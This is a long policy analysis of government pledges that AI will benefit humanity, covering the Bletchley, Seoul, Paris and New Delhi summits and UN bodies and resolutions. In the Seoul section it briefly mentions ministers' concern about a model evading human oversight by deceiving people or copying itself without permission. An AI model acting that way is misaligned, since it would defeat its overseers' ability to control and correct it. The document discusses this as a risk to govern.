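# Intergovernmental pledges that AI will benefit all humanity, and the bodies meant to carry them out

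## What have governments promised, and what would count as keeping the promise?

Since 2023, governments have declared at AI summits and in the United Nations that advanced AI should benefit all of humanity. Advanced AI here means the most capable general-purpose systems and their successors, which summit texts often call "frontier AI". Such a declaration is a pledge, which states what governments intend or favour but creates no legal duty. Some pledges have led to implementing bodies, which are organisations, forums or funds set up to act on them. The main ones are the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the Panel), 40 experts whom the UN General Assembly appointed in February 2026; the Global Dialogue on AI Governance (the Dialogue), a yearly UN meeting first held in Geneva in July 2026; and Current AI, a foundation for public-interest AI launched at the Paris summit in February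 2025.

The wording of the promise has hardly changed in three years. In November 2023, 28 countries and the European Union affirmed the need for AI's opportunities "to be used for good and for all" in *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), published by the UK government. The participants in the AI Impact Summit (2026) in New Delhi wrote that "AI's promise is best realized only when its benefits are shared by humanity". In November 2026, the French president's office published the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), whose signatories want advanced AI to be "safe, secure, useful, and widely available to all".

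None of these sentences specifies who has to share the benefits. With most technologies that omission does limited harm, because prices fall, people buy the product, and each state taxes the firms on its own territory. It would matter much more if AI came to produce much of the world's income. Profits would then be concentrated in the few countries where the owners of AI systems pay tax, and other countries could lose wages and tax revenue with nothing to tax in their place. Whether their citizens received any of the gains would depend on decisions made abroad. If AI systems also came to do much of what officials, doctors and judges do now, whoever set the systems' aims would govern part of the lives of people who had no say in those aims.

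Senior UN figures think this shift has begun. According to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026), Secretary-General António Guterres told a summit in Bridgetown, Barbados, that power is moving "from States, from governing institutions to a small number of companies and persons". He had already warned of AI "haves" and "have-nots" in his speech at the Paris summit, published by the United Nations. Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) quotes Maria Ressa, co-chair of the Panel, as warning that "the forces driving AI forward are not the forces that will deliver its benefits". These are judgements by people who speak for UN institutions, not measurements of where income or power has gone, and Guterres also argued in Bridgetown that the UN has the legitimacy to lead. But he conceded that the UN is poorly equipped for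 the shift, which someone who only wanted a larger role for it would be less likely to say.

### Which texts bind, and whom

News reports use "agreement", "declaration" and "resolution" rather loosely, and the legal differences between them are large.

A summit declaration is a text that governments agree at a meeting. It binds nobody, no parliament ratifies it and no court can enforce it. The New Delhi participants acknowledged this when they took note of a charter on access to AI resources "as a voluntary and non-binding framework". AFP, in The Daily Tribune's *Global summit calls for ‘secure, trustworthy and robust AI’*, counted 86 signatory countries and found no concrete commitment to regulate. The Indian information portal Vikaspedia later gave 91 countries and organisations. The Bridgetown summit's closing text has the same standing. Berliner Zeitung's *Größter Machttransfer in der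 Geschichte der Menschheit* described it as a political appeal without firm funding commitments.

A treaty binds only the states that consent to it, usually by ratifying it. A document can be a treaty whatever its title. In 1994 the International Court of Justice held that the signed minutes of a meeting between foreign ministers bound Qatar and Bahrain, because the ministers had recorded commitments in them. The AI summit texts are not treaties because the governments chose words that commit them to nothing enforceable. Even a treaty on AI would reach companies only through the laws of the states that joined, and it would place no obligations on the states that host the leading AI companies if they stayed out.

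A General Assembly resolution falls somewhere in between. Each of the 193 UN members has one vote in the Assembly. Under the UN Charter, the Assembly may recommend almost anything to states, and states may ignore the recommendation. Its decisions do take effect inside the UN, where it can create bodies, appoint people to them and set the organisation's budget, to which members must contribute. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), the resolution behind the Panel and the Dialogue, contains both decisions and recommendations. The Assembly "establishes" the two bodies, "requires" candidates for the Panel to disclose conflicts of interest and "requests" the Secretary-General to draw up a list of members. But it "encourages" states, companies and foundations to help pay through voluntary contributions. The Assembly can therefore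 create an institution without obliging any government or company to follow that institution's recommendations.

A larger vote does not make a General Assembly resolution binding. The Assembly adopted its first resolution on AI by consensus on 21 March 2024, as 王 (2026) recounts in *联合国大会通过首个有关人工智能的决议*. A Chinese resolution on AI cooperation followed in July 2024 with the support of 140 countries, according to Vedomosti's *В Генассамблее ООН приняли резолюцию по ИИ, предложенную Россией* (2026). There was no longer consensus by November 2026, when Russia proposed a text warning against a handful of companies and states monopolising AI. The Assembly's Second Committee, which handles economic questions, approved it by 79 votes to 57 over American and European objections. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026), which relies on the UN's press release,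 reports 47 abstentions, while the Russian outlets report 42. Vedomosti's headline says the Assembly adopted the resolution, but the committee vote only sent the draft to the full Assembly, which was due to consider it in December, according to CNews' *Россия добилась принятия в ООН своей резолюции о развитии ИИ* (2026). Even if the Assembly adopts it, the resolution will be a recommendation that several of the governments best placed to act on it have already rejected.

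Security Council decisions are the strongest of these instruments. The Council has 15 members, but under Article 25 of the Charter every UN member, including those without a seat, agrees to carry out its decisions. A decision on a matter of substance needs nine votes and no veto from China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom or the United States. The Council can also debate a subject or issue a statement. A meeting such as the one it held on AI on 23 September 2026 does not bind anyone by itself.

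### Two questions that the promise leaves open

If governments had an AI system plan a river basin for the next hundred years, it would have to weigh the interests of farmers alive today against those of people not yet born, and perhaps both against those of the fish. Engineering facts don't determine those weights, and neither does the phrase "benefit humanity", which fits both a plan that favours the living and one that favours their descendants. If nobody else chooses the weights, the company that trains the system will do so by default. That choice is about long-term AI values, meaning the aims and moral principles that AI systems powerful enough to shape the future would serve.

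The summit texts touch on this question but don't answer it. At Bletchley, governments worried about "alignment with human intent" without settling whose intent they meant. In New Delhi, they agreed to work towards a common view of "how AI could be made to serve humanity" while leaving each state's sovereignty intact, but they gave nobody the job of answering the question.

Benefit distribution means a transfer of income, access or ownership from those who gain most from AI to others under a set rule. The rule distinguishes it from a gift. If an American company's AI agents took over the bookkeeping of firms in Bridgetown, Barbados, the firms would save money, the bookkeepers would lose their wages, and the company would book most of its profit in the United States. A distribution rule would specify whether any of that profit goes back to Barbados and, if so, how much, for how long, and whether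 to the government or to the bookkeepers.

It also differs from capacity-building, which helps a country gain the skills, data, computing power and institutions to use or govern AI itself. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that the participants at Bridgetown proposed shared regional pools of graphics processors, the chips that AI systems run on. Such pools might narrow the AI divide, the gap between countries that have computing power, data and skills for AI and those that lack them, but they would not entitle anyone to a share of the income from AI.

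The question of how to share AI profits can be settled separately from the question of who chooses the values of AI systems. A fund could pay every adult on earth an equal share of the profits while one company still decided what its systems pursued. Or an assembly of all nations could write the principles for those systems while shareholders kept the profits. The questions overlap somewhat, since any rule for sharing money rests on a moral judgement, and a system with generous aims might do some sharing unprompted. But sharing profits requires a way to collect money and pay it out, while choosing values requires some control over how companies train AI systems and which systems they may put to use.

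### What it takes to have authority

Authority, in the sense that matters here, is a power to decide a defined matter, and it has five parts. The committee that sets interest rates at the Bank of England, Britain's central bank, has all of them:

- There is a named holder, the nine-member Monetary Policy Committee.
- It has a defined matter to decide. The committee sets Bank Rate, the interest that the Bank pays commercial banks on the money they keep with it, and has no say over taxes or wages.
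- There is a decision rule: each member has one vote, the majority wins, and the Governor breaks a tie.
- The committee has the means to carry its decision out. The Bank itself pays the rate, so the new rate takes effect without anybody's further permission, and the rates that savers and borrowers face tend to follow.
- A date sets the power in motion. The law requires at least eight meetings a year, so the committee cannot leave the question alone because it is awkward.

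Removing one part of such a body changes what kind of body it is. From 1997 a group of economists met in London as the "Shadow Monetary Policy Committee", under the Institute of Economic Affairs, a think-tank. They had a name, a subject, votes and regular meetings, and some of their advice may well have been better than the real committee's. They lacked only the means to put their decisions into effect, so they could give advice, but no bank had to pay a different rate because of it.

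The British Treasury sets the inflation target, and the central bank's committee decides which interest rate will best meet it. One body can therefore set a goal while another chooses how to meet it. A body might, for example, have real authority over how companies test AI systems but none over what the systems are for.

A treaty can also be legally binding without giving anyone the authority to decide anything, for example if it obliged states only to "cooperate" on AI. Recent UN proposals contain some of the five parts and lack others. At Bridgetown, Guterres asked states to develop a framework for managing AI risks within a year, which set a deadline but named no holder or decision rule. His proposed Global Fund for AI Capacity-Building has a name, a purpose and, according to Berliner Zeitung, a target of about three billion dollars in initial pledges. The summit's closing text named no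 donors.

This standard might seem unfair. Mobile phones reached most of the world without a global phone authority, and AI could spread the same way. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, told the Bridgetown summit that AI needs to spread faster, especially in the global South. If cheap AI tools did reach everyone, a good part of the promise would be fulfilled without any new body. On a literal reading, governments have also kept some of their word already, since those at Bletchley looked forward to meeting again in 2024 and a summit in Seoul followed that May.

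Both points are fair, but they concern cases where sharing suits the people who hold the gains. A promise to all of humanity is tested when sharing does not suit them, such as when a company could earn more by restricting access or a government prefers that AI serve only its own citizens' values. Keeping the promise then depends on someone with the authority to overrule them and enforce the decision. That authority would make someone accountable for the promise, but it would not guarantee a good result. Central banks, for example, have authority over monetary policy and still often miss their targets.

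### Texts and bodies, November 2023 to December 2026

The summits and the UN process ran side by side. The Council of the European Union's *Endorsement of the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial intelligence* (2025) places the Paris summit in a series that began at Bletchley and continued in Seoul. The UN formed its High-level Advisory Body on AI in October 2023, shortly before Bletchley, and the body later published *Governing AI for Humanity*. The Dialogue formally launched in September 2025, according to IISD, a sustainable-development institute, more than nine months before its first full meeting.

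Much of this concerns only civil AI. The AI Action Summit's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) says so in an opening note and adds that earlier summits took the same approach. The General Assembly kept military AI out of the remit of the Panel and the Dialogue, and Russia's draft leaves it out too. Guterres said at Bridgetown that two countries and a limited number of companies are able to turn AI into weapons, so these texts do not cover a large part of AI's power.

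| Date | Text or body |
|---|---|
| 1–2 November 2023 | Bletchley Declaration, which the UK government publishes |
| 21 March 2024 | The General Assembly adopts its first resolution on AI |
| May 2024 | AI Seoul Summit |
| 1 July 2024 | The General Assembly adopts China's resolution on AI capacity-building |
| September 2024 | The Advisory Body publishes its final report |
| 22 September 2024 | The General Assembly adopts the Pact for the Future, with the Global Digital Compact (the Compact) as an annex |
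| 10–11 February 2025 | The AI Action Summit in Paris issues its Statement; Current AI launches |
| 26 August 2025 | The UN General Assembly creates the Panel and the Dialogue |
| 25 September 2025 | Formal launch of the Dialogue |
| February 2026 | The General Assembly appoints the Panel's 40 members |
| 18–19 February 2026 | The AI Impact Summit meets in New Delhi and agrees its declaration |
| 1 July 2026 | The Panel releases its preliminary report |
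| 6–7 July 2026 | First Dialogue, in Geneva |
| 23 September 2026 | Security Council meeting on AI |
| 9 November 2026 | The Élysée publishes the Paris Call |
| 22 November 2026 | The Panel releases a brief on capacity-building |
| 23 November 2026 | Bridgetown Call to Action on AI Safety for Humanity |
| 25 November 2026 | The Second Committee approves Russia's draft resolution |
| December 2026 | The full General Assembly is due to consider Russia's draft |

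## What did the summits from Bletchley to New Delhi commit governments to?

Governments endorsed at least one text at each of the four AI summits between November 2023 and February 2026. None of these texts has legal force, so their verbs are the best guide to what the signatories took on. A government that "resolves" to do something announces an intention, and others can later criticize it for not acting. One that "recognizes" something agrees that it is true or important but does not say it will act. To "take note" is weaker still. The UN General Assembly stated in 2001 that the phrase means neither approval nor disapproval in its own documents.

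Governments "resolved" to do something four times at Bletchley. Ministers did so once in Seoul, and nobody did in Paris or New Delhi. Over the same period, the number of endorsing states rose from 28 to 90. The summits seem to have given up some substance to gain signatures, but strong wording was a poor predictor of which projects survived.

### Bletchley, November 2023

Britain capped attendance at the first summit at 100 people from 30 countries, chosen largely for their advanced AI capabilities, according to *France's AI Action Summit*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS. The group was still mixed, with China and the United States alongside Saudi Arabia, Kenya and Ukraine. New Zealand added its name to the summit's declaration in October 2024.

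The Bletchley Declaration's main sentence on benefit to humanity is about safety. The signatories affirmed that "for the good of all" AI should be safe, human-centric, trustworthy and responsible, from design through to use. Their language on developing countries was softer. They "welcome" policies that "could help" those countries strengthen their AI capacity, but the declaration offers no money.

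In the UK government's text of the declaration, governments resolved to work together on the broad range of AI risks through existing forums, cooperate more on the most capable systems, support an international network of research on the safety of those systems, and continue a global dialogue. On the most capable systems, they undertook "to identify, understand and as appropriate act", which leaves each government free to decide that no action is appropriate. They also accepted that their national rules might differ. They said companies building unusually powerful systems have a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety, but only encouraged them to be open about how they measure and limit dangerous capabilities.

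The next day, a smaller group went somewhat further. In the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), a statement by the summit's chair, the leaders of ten countries and the EU and ten companies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta, recognised the importance of bringing governments and AI developers together. China was not in this group. The UK government also told Parliament that it had launched the world's first AI Safety Institute, a public body for testing AI systems and researching their safety, and that Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner, would lead a report on the state of the science. Much of what survives from Bletchley began with these side arrangements.

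### Seoul, May 2024

The Seoul summit produced three texts, collected in the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). On the first day, leaders of ten countries and the EU signed the Seoul Declaration and an annexed Statement of Intent on safety science. These were the same governments as in the Bletchley statement on testing. On the second day, ministers from 27 countries and the EU agreed a longer Ministerial Statement. Compared with Bletchley, this wider group added Mexico and New Zealand but no longer included China, Brazil and Ireland.

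The ministers' statement goes further on benefits than any other summit text. It says "we recognize that the benefits of AI should be shared equitably". "Equitably" implies a standard that a division of the gains could fail to meet, whereas nearly any outcome can count as "for the good of all". But the ministers did not define the word, and they recognised the principle without committing to it. They used the firmer phrase "we are committed" for AI education, digital literacy and capacity-building, which governments can provide without anyone giving up income.

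The texts also differ on values, probably because different governments agreed to them. The ten leaders and the EU wanted cooperation on AI to "protect and promote democratic values, the rule of law and human rights". The ministers' group included Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, and its statement leaves out democracy. It mentions human rights and "our shared values" but doesn't list those values. Twenty-seven friendly governments could not call them "democratic", which helps explain why a text for the whole world has to stay vague.

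The most definite task in any of the four summits' texts concerned safety thresholds, the levels of ability or tendencies in behaviour beyond which a model would pose a severe risk unless its developer added safeguards. The ministers gave the examples of a model that could meaningfully help someone trying to make a chemical or biological weapon, and one that could evade human oversight by deceiving people or copying itself without permission. They planned to work with companies, researchers and civil society to identify these thresholds, "with the ambition of developing proposals" before the next summit, in France.

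This plan had a subject, a list of participants and a deadline, which is more than most summit pledges include, but no person or body was responsible for finishing it. The Paris Statement, issued nine months later, contains no thresholds and does not mention the plan.

### The report, the institutes and the companies' promises

Three projects from the Bletchley and Seoul period continued after the summits. The best established is the report that Bengio leads. An interim edition came out in time for Seoul, where the ministers made their only resolution, to work together on "future evidence-based reports on AI risk". The first full edition came out in January 2025 as the *International AI Safety Report*, and Bengio presented the second in New Delhi in February 2026.

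Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026), written by researchers who attended the New Delhi summit, describes the report's new edition as notably concrete and clear about immature tests and gaps in the evidence. The edition covers the abilities and emerging risks of general-purpose AI, including agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own). It also covers ways to manage those risks, such as model tests and "if-then" commitments, under which a company promises set safeguards if a model shows a given dangerous ability. By design, the report summarises research and recommends no policies. The leaders in Seoul said they would use it to "guide and align" their policies "where appropriate", so any effect depends on each government.

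In the Statement of Intent, the leaders expressed only a "shared ambition to develop an international network" of safety institutes. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024) reported this as an agreement to launch one, which overstated the text, but the network did hold its first meeting in San Francisco that November. Its members exchange testing methods and run joint tests. In December 2025 it changed its name from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

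The network's two best-known members have also dropped the word "safety" from their names. Britain's institute is now the AI Security Institute, and the American one is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The American center was still convening the network in March 2026, according to Brookings. The new names reflect a change in political preferences, but model testing has continued.

These institutes can examine a system without necessarily having the power to stop its release. Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, explained the British arrangement to Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights in February 2026 (*Human Rights and the regulation of artificial intelligence*, 2026, uncorrected transcript). The institute works with the large developers, assesses their models before release and supports their efforts to reduce risks. Most British regulators check compliance only after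 a product is out. When Baroness Chakrabarti, a committee member, asked which regulators could block a system beforehand, he gave the example of the law on automated decision-making, which sets conditions that an organisation has to meet first. She said Britain has no general system of prior approval for AI like the one it has for medicines, and he defended the arrangement without disputing her description.

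In Seoul, companies made their own promises, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which the leaders noted in their declaration. Sixteen companies signed at first, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and the Chinese firm Zhipu. Each agreed to publish a safety framework before the Paris summit that would set out the level of risk it considered intolerable and how it would keep its systems below that level. The companies also promised not to develop or deploy any system they could not keep below that level.

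This last promise is stricter than anything the governments signed at the four summits. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon published frameworks in the days before Paris, so the deadline had some effect. But each company chooses its own thresholds and judges whether it has crossed them. When a member of the UK Parliament asked what the government was doing to make signatories honour their promises, the technology minister Feryal Clark (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence*, replied that it expected them to "stand by their agreements" and that the AI Security Institute was in discussion with all the major developers. Relying on such discussions may work reasonably well while companies want good relations with the institute, but the commitments include no penalty for a company that abandons them.

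In a parallel effort, the G7 group of rich democracies began the Hiroshima Process in 2023. It has a voluntary code of conduct for AI developers, which the leaders in Seoul supported putting into practice. To make companies' conduct easier to compare, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly rich countries, now runs a reporting framework in which companies describe what they do to follow the code. Brookings reports that the framework launched around the time of the Paris summit and that a second version is in preparation.

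The commitments that lasted each have someone who pays for them and does the work. The British government houses the safety report's secretariat, national governments fund the institutes, and the companies employ the people who write their frameworks. Nobody filled that role for the thresholds. On this record, a summit's wording seems to matter less than whether one participant is willing to run the project without waiting for the others.

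### Paris, February 2025

France wanted a large summit. CSIS counted more than 1,000 participants from over 100 countries, and notes that the size made consensus much harder to reach but helped France attract investment, of which it announced more than €109 billion. The Prime Minister of Canada (2025) published the Paris Statement with a list of 60 signatories: 58 states, the European Union and the African Union Commission. CSIS gives a total of 61. China and India signed, but the United States and Britain, which had both signed at Bletchley and Seoul, did not.

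Much of the Statement describes things that had already happened. The participants "have identified priorities", "have launched" a platform and "have discussed" AI and energy, the last for the first time at a summit in the series. The Statement comes closest to mentioning benefit to humanity when it says the platform is meant to support an AI ecosystem "advancing the public interest of all, for all and by all". The platform, a public-interest initiative, became the foundation Current AI. The participants also welcomed an observatory on AI's energy use with the International Energy Agency and recognised a need to learn more about AI's effects on jobs through a network of observatories.

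One of the Statement's six priorities is to make innovation thrive while "avoiding market concentration". None of the other three summits' texts mentions market concentration, although it affects who gains from AI. If five companies sell nearly all the world's advanced AI, their shareholders will collect most of the profit however many people use the products. The signatories set out no measure to avoid concentration, such as instructing national competition authorities to examine AI mergers together.

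On safety, the Paris participants mostly referred to earlier summits. They commended Bletchley and Seoul, noted the voluntary commitments made there, and promised to keep addressing "the risks of AI to information integrity", meaning false and misleading material. The Statement does not mention weapons or the loss of human control, which had worried the ministers in Seoul. Its firmest commitment concerned the UN. The participants "reaffirmed their commitment to initiate" the Panel and the Dialogue, but they had already promised this in the Compact, so Paris added little beyond pressure. The General Assembly created both bodies six months later.

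### Two refusals for different reasons

On the day Britain declined to sign the Paris declaration, a government spokesperson said ministers agreed with much of the text but felt it lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not sufficiently address "harder questions around national security", according to the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*. In July 2025 Baroness Twycross (2025), writing to another peer on the government's behalf, gave the same two reasons in almost the same words and noted that Britain had signed other agreements in Paris, on sustainability and cybersecurity.

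The complaint describes the Statement accurately, since the text has no passage on national security and its treatment of governance is mostly a list of other forums. But the Bletchley Declaration, which Britain wrote and was proud of, was no clearer about how the world should govern AI. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, told the BBC that it was "difficult to pinpoint" what the government disagreed with. Others suspected that Britain was following Washington, which Downing Street denied. The British trade body UKAI cautiously welcomed the refusal, partly because it thought this would preserve the chance to work closely with American partners.

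The United States declined to give its reasons, according to the Law Gazette. LBC's *UK appears not to have signed leaders' declaration at AI summit* (2025) mentions reports that American officials had objected to wording about "sustainable and inclusive AI", but no public statement confirmed them. The best evidence of the American view is Vice President JD Vance's speech at the summit. The law firm Mintz's *Vice President Vance Delivers Remarks at AI Summit, Overviews AI Priorities* (2025) summarises his four aims: to make American AI the global gold standard, avoid excessive regulation, remove ideological bias from AI and follow a path that favours workers. The declaration fitted those aims badly, because it called for more international coordination and linked AI to gender equality and sustainability.

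If this reading is right, the two governments stayed out for nearly opposite reasons. Britain said the text did too little on governance and security, while the Trump administration seems to have thought it called for too much governance of the wrong kind.

### New Delhi, February 2026

The fourth summit, in New Delhi, was the first in the global South and by far the largest, with attendance of 300,000 according to Brookings. *World Leaders Near Declaration on AI, Indian Government Says* (Perrigo, Time, 2026) described it as being as much a trade fair as a diplomatic meeting. Fortune (2026) reported hopes that the summit would help middle powers, countries with some influence but no major AI companies, stop the gains from AI from concentrating in a handful of American and Chinese companies. Fortune judged the week "big on investment, thinner on binding commitments".

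India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) lists the final endorsers as 90 states, the European Union and the International Fund for Agricultural Development (IFAD), a UN agency that finances farming in poor countries. This list replaces the lower counts from the first days after the summit. Thirty-nine of the 90 states were not on the Paris list, including the United States, Britain, Russia, Iran, Israel, Bangladesh and Ethiopia. Seven states from the Paris list were missing, including Nigeria and South Africa, two of Africa's largest economies. China endorsed the text, though Perrigo observed that it was all but absent from the summit, which fell in the week of the Chinese New Year.

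A government could endorse the declaration while hardly attending the summit, which suggests that little negotiation was left to do. Officials in Brussels had circulated a draft, the Council of the European Union's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), nine days before the declaration's date. The draft has the same pillars, platforms and promises as the final version. The later changes corrected grammar and filled in the list of countries.

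The preamble's sentence about sharing AI's benefits with humanity expresses only what the endorsers "believe" and commits them to no task. The body of the declaration covers seven pillars, which the Indian hosts called chakras, and each has at least one voluntary platform or document.

| Pillar | Platform or document | How governments responded to it |
|---|---|---|
| Democratizing AI resources | Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI, a framework to promote access to basic AI resources | "take note" |
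| Economic growth and social good | Global AI Impact Commons, a platform for copying and enlarging successful uses of AI | "take note" |
| Secure and trusted AI | Trusted AI Commons, a collection of tools, benchmarks and good practice, with a guidance note | "recognize the development" |
| Science | International Network of AI for Science Institutions, to connect researchers and pool their AI capabilities | "take note" |
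| Access for social empowerment | An unnamed platform for exchanging knowledge and practices that others can scale up | "take note of the development" |
| Human capital | Guiding principles for reskilling and a playbook on AI workforce development | "take note" |
| Resilience, innovation and efficiency | Guiding principles on resilient, innovative and efficient AI, and a playbook on resilient AI infrastructure | "recognize" the principles, "take note" of the playbook |

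The declaration uses the word "voluntary" ten times, at least once under every pillar. Even the security pillar relies on "industry-led voluntary measures", technical solutions and "appropriate policy frameworks" that it does not specify.

The Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI comes closest to addressing how AI is shared. It aims to promote access to the basic resources for AI and support innovation that suits local needs, and its endorsers recognised that affordable access would be "critical to enabling all countries" to build and use AI. But the declaration doesn't set a price or a quantity, or name a supplier. Mozambique endorsed the text, but its technology ministry could not use it to claim computing time from anyone. Affordable access still depends on a willing seller or donor.

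The Global AI Impact Commons has a more modest aim that might be easier to achieve. Suppose a state government in India finds that a phone app helps farmers recognise crop disease from photographs. The Commons is meant to help Tanzania find that app, adapt it and use it more widely. If the Commons works, it could spare poor countries much trial and error. It shares knowledge of how to use AI but doesn't change who owns the underlying systems or earns income from them.

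It is unclear whether any of these platforms has done much since February 2026. The declaration sets no budget, host institution or starting date for any of them, and it contains no request for progress reports. The Trusted AI Commons and the social-empowerment platform were still in "development" when governments endorsed the text. The playbooks differ because a finished document can be useful without an organisation behind it.

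Under its human-capital pillar, the declaration offers workers who lose their jobs voluntary principles for retraining, but it contains nothing about who would pay for the training or support them in the meantime. This gap mattered a great deal in India, the host country, where AI tools that write software could displace part of a vast technology workforce. Perrigo found that the summit made little mention of this danger, while AI executives promoted those tools from the stage. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, claimed that advanced AI might bring India annual growth of 25 per cent, a number he conceded might "sound absurd". Programmers could still lose their jobs even if he turned out to be right.

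Companies also made two voluntary promises in New Delhi, called the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments. The first, as Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI 'for growth and good' endorsed at global summit* describes it, is to work together on evidence about AI's effects on jobs, skills and productivity. The second aims to make AI perform better in under-represented languages. Both could do some good, since governments can hardly tax or compensate for effects that they can't see. In Seoul, companies had promised to hold back a system that they could not make safe. Perrigo noted that the New Delhi commitments made no overt mention of the earlier summits' attempts to coordinate on AI's risks.

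### Why Washington and London signed this time

Neither government seems to have published a reason for endorsing the declaration. The White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026) describes the American delegation's speeches and programmes without mentioning the declaration. The day before the text came out, Michael Kratsios, the head of the delegation, told the summit that "we totally reject global governance of AI" (*Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, 2026). He also warned countries against joining international efforts that are "purely symbolic", which makes the American signature on a voluntary declaration look slightly odd.

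Brookings suggests that the endorsement may show some openness to voluntary cooperation even while the administration rejects binding rules and new international bodies. The declaration's wording supports that interpretation. It never mentions the United Nations or uses the words "governance", "safety", "risk", "inclusive", "sustainable" or "human rights". Its promise to respect national sovereignty also matched the main theme of Kratsios' speech. The declaration contained little of whatever had kept the United States from endorsing the Paris statement.

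China's presence does not explain these omissions, incidentally. China had signed at Bletchley and in Paris, and both of those texts mention human rights.

The United States also brought its own plan for spreading AI. Kratsios announced that several agencies, including the Export-Import Bank and the International Development Finance Corporation, had begun programmes to help developing countries pay for American chips, cloud services and models. The Treasury was launching a fund at the World Bank for countries that struggle to adopt AI, and a new branch of the Peace Corps, the American volunteer service, would send technical volunteers. He presented this as sharing the benefits of American AI. Some of it is capacity-building and could well help the countries that receive it. But the financing pays for purchases from American companies, so income flows to the United States, whereas benefit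 distribution would move it the other way.

A vague text also let governments sign for incompatible purposes. The European Commission's *European Union endorses Leaders' Declaration at AI Summit in India* (2026) presents the endorsement as part of the EU's commitment to "strengthening global AI governance", which Kratsios rejected in the same week. Both sides could sign because the declaration requires neither to act on its view or give it up.

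Britain's decision to sign in New Delhi is harder to explain, because its reasons for not signing in Paris apply even more strongly to the New Delhi text. Applied consistently, they would have led it to decline again. Britain said the Paris Statement lacked practical clarity on global governance, and the New Delhi text doesn't contain the word "governance". The New Delhi text does have a pillar on security, but it says only that it "remains important" to understand AI's "potential security aspects".

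The UK government (2026) said before the New Delhi summit that it wanted to champion AI's power to bring growth, new jobs and better public services. Narayan, a British minister, told the parliamentary committee afterwards that the talks there had been "much more rooted in the lived experience of people", with attention to child safety and to small AI models that run on cheap phones. He called the conversation at Bletchley "very insular" and "elite", with some 250 people discussing "super long-term risk".

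Narayan had a point about who attended, and a farmer in Bihar has good reason to care about a cheap AI model that runs on a phone. But while a ministry can protect children online under national law, it cannot decide alone what values AI should have in the long term or how its benefits should be distributed. The change of subject he welcomed made summits less likely to take up either question.

### The four summits' texts compared

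| | Bletchley, 2023 | Seoul, 2024 | Paris, 2025 | New Delhi, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Endorsers | 28 states and the EU; New Zealand later | Declaration: 10 states and the EU. Ministerial Statement: 27 states and the EU | 58 states, the EU and the African Union Commission on the first list | 90 states, the EU and IFAD |
| Safety | Warning of possible "catastrophic" harm; four resolutions to cooperate | Weapons and loss of human oversight as severe risks; plan for thresholds | Praise for earlier summits; continued work on false information and transparency | "Secure, trustworthy and robust" AI through voluntary measures and unspecified policy frameworks |
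| Benefit sharing | AI "for good and for all"; support in principle for capacity-building | Benefits "should be shared equitably"; commitment to education and capacity-building | Smaller digital divides, less market concentration, a public-interest platform | Benefits "shared by humanity"; voluntary charter on access |
| Values | Human-centric AI; human rights | Leaders: democratic values and human rights. Ministers: human rights and "our shared values" | AI that is ethical and based on human rights; gender equality and linguistic diversity | A shared understanding of how AI can serve humanity, with respect for national sovereignty |
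| Follow-up | Another meeting in 2024 | The Paris summit; reports, network of institutes, proposals on thresholds | The Panel and the Dialogue; observatories on energy and jobs | "Continued cooperation"; voluntary platforms |

The wording in the benefit-sharing row gets no firmer after Seoul, and no entry sets a rate, names a payer or gives any recipient a right to claim. The values row shifts from a list of principles towards an agreement to keep talking, which may be the more honest position for a group that includes Iran, Israel, Russia and Ukraine.

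Brookings reports that Switzerland has announced it will host the next summit in Geneva in 2027. The New Delhi declaration does not mention that meeting and sets no task for governments to finish before it, so Switzerland will be fairly free to set the agenda.

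## What did the UN advisory body recommend, and what did states adopt?

Most of the world's governments were not represented at Bletchley or Seoul. Guterres convened the High-level Advisory Body on AI (the Advisory Body) to propose forms of AI governance that could include all governments. Its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, came out on 19 September 2024. Three days later, world leaders adopted the Global Digital Compact, a UN text on digital cooperation that includes several of the same ideas, usually in a looser form.

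The Advisory Body had 39 members from 33 countries, whom Guterres chose from over 2,000 nominations, according to the UN. James Manyika, a senior executive at Google, co-chaired it with Carme Artigas, who had been Spain's secretary of state for AI. The members included Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer; the AI minister of the United Arab Emirates; and Paolo Benanti, a Franciscan friar. All served in a personal capacity, so their support for a proposal did not commit their employers or governments to it.

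The members wrote an interim report in less than two months and the final one in less than three. Between the two, they consulted more than 2,000 participants, received over 250 written submissions and held 18 expert discussions, called "deep dives", on subjects from children to weapons, according to a UN press release (2024).

The final report represents what the advisory body's members called a "majority consensus". No member had to endorse every point, and together they affirmed "broad, but not unilateral" agreement, presumably meaning "not unanimous". The report contains no votes or dissents, so readers cannot tell how many members supported a given sentence.

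### Seven initiatives and 118 absent countries

The UN's AI Advisory Body based its diagnosis on a count of which countries had joined seven prominent AI initiatives outside the UN. These were the OECD AI principles, the G20 AI principles, the Council of Europe's drafting group for its AI convention, a 2022 declaration by the Global Partnership on AI, a 2023 G7 ministers' statement, the Bletchley Declaration and the Seoul Ministerial Statement. Seven countries (Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States) were party to all of them, and 118 were party to none.

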